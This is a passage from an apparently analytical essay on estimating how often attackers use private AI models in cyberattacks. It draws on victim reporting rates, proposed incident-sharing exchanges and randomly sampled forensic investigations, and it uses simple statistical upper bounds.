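Victims can report an attack whichever model the attacker used, so their reports are the best hope of learning about private use. However, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. If the same rate applies to AI-assisted attacks, and investigators recognize AI in a fifth of those reported, they would identify 3% of all such attacks. Finding none would then give an upper limit of 100 attacks, or 50 if the reporting rate doubled.

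Companies have shown some interest in reporting incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes an August 2026 proposal from members of an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations. They want a confidential, independently governed exchange for reports of security incidents and near misses involving AI, with the same rules for open and proprietary systems. It seems designed mainly for failures of companies' own AI agents, but victims of criminals' agents could use something similar. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable because failed attacks seldom become public.

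The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague or overly broad reporting duties would produce so many reports that important ones get lost, and that tight deadlines lead to unreliable reports because the investigation has barely started. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers combining mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary reporting below it. It also considers whether reporters should be anonymous. Anonymity would encourage embarrassed victims to come forward but make it harder to ask them follow-up questions about the model.

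Few victims can investigate deeply enough to learn which models attackers used, so more reports alone won't reveal this. A government could instead choose 200 reported break-ins at random each year and pay for a thorough investigation of each. If none showed signs of a private model, the surgeons' rule would give an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5% of reported break-ins, assuming investigators would always recognize a private model. If they recognized one only a fifth of the time, the limit would be 7.5%, which is still far more informative than silence from a provider that such attackers never use. The investigations would be expensive, and some victims would refuse to hand over their logs. But Hugging Face's use of AI agents to analyze its own break-in suggests that the cost is falling, and 200 cases chosen at random would be less biased than thousands that came to light because an attacker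 was careless.
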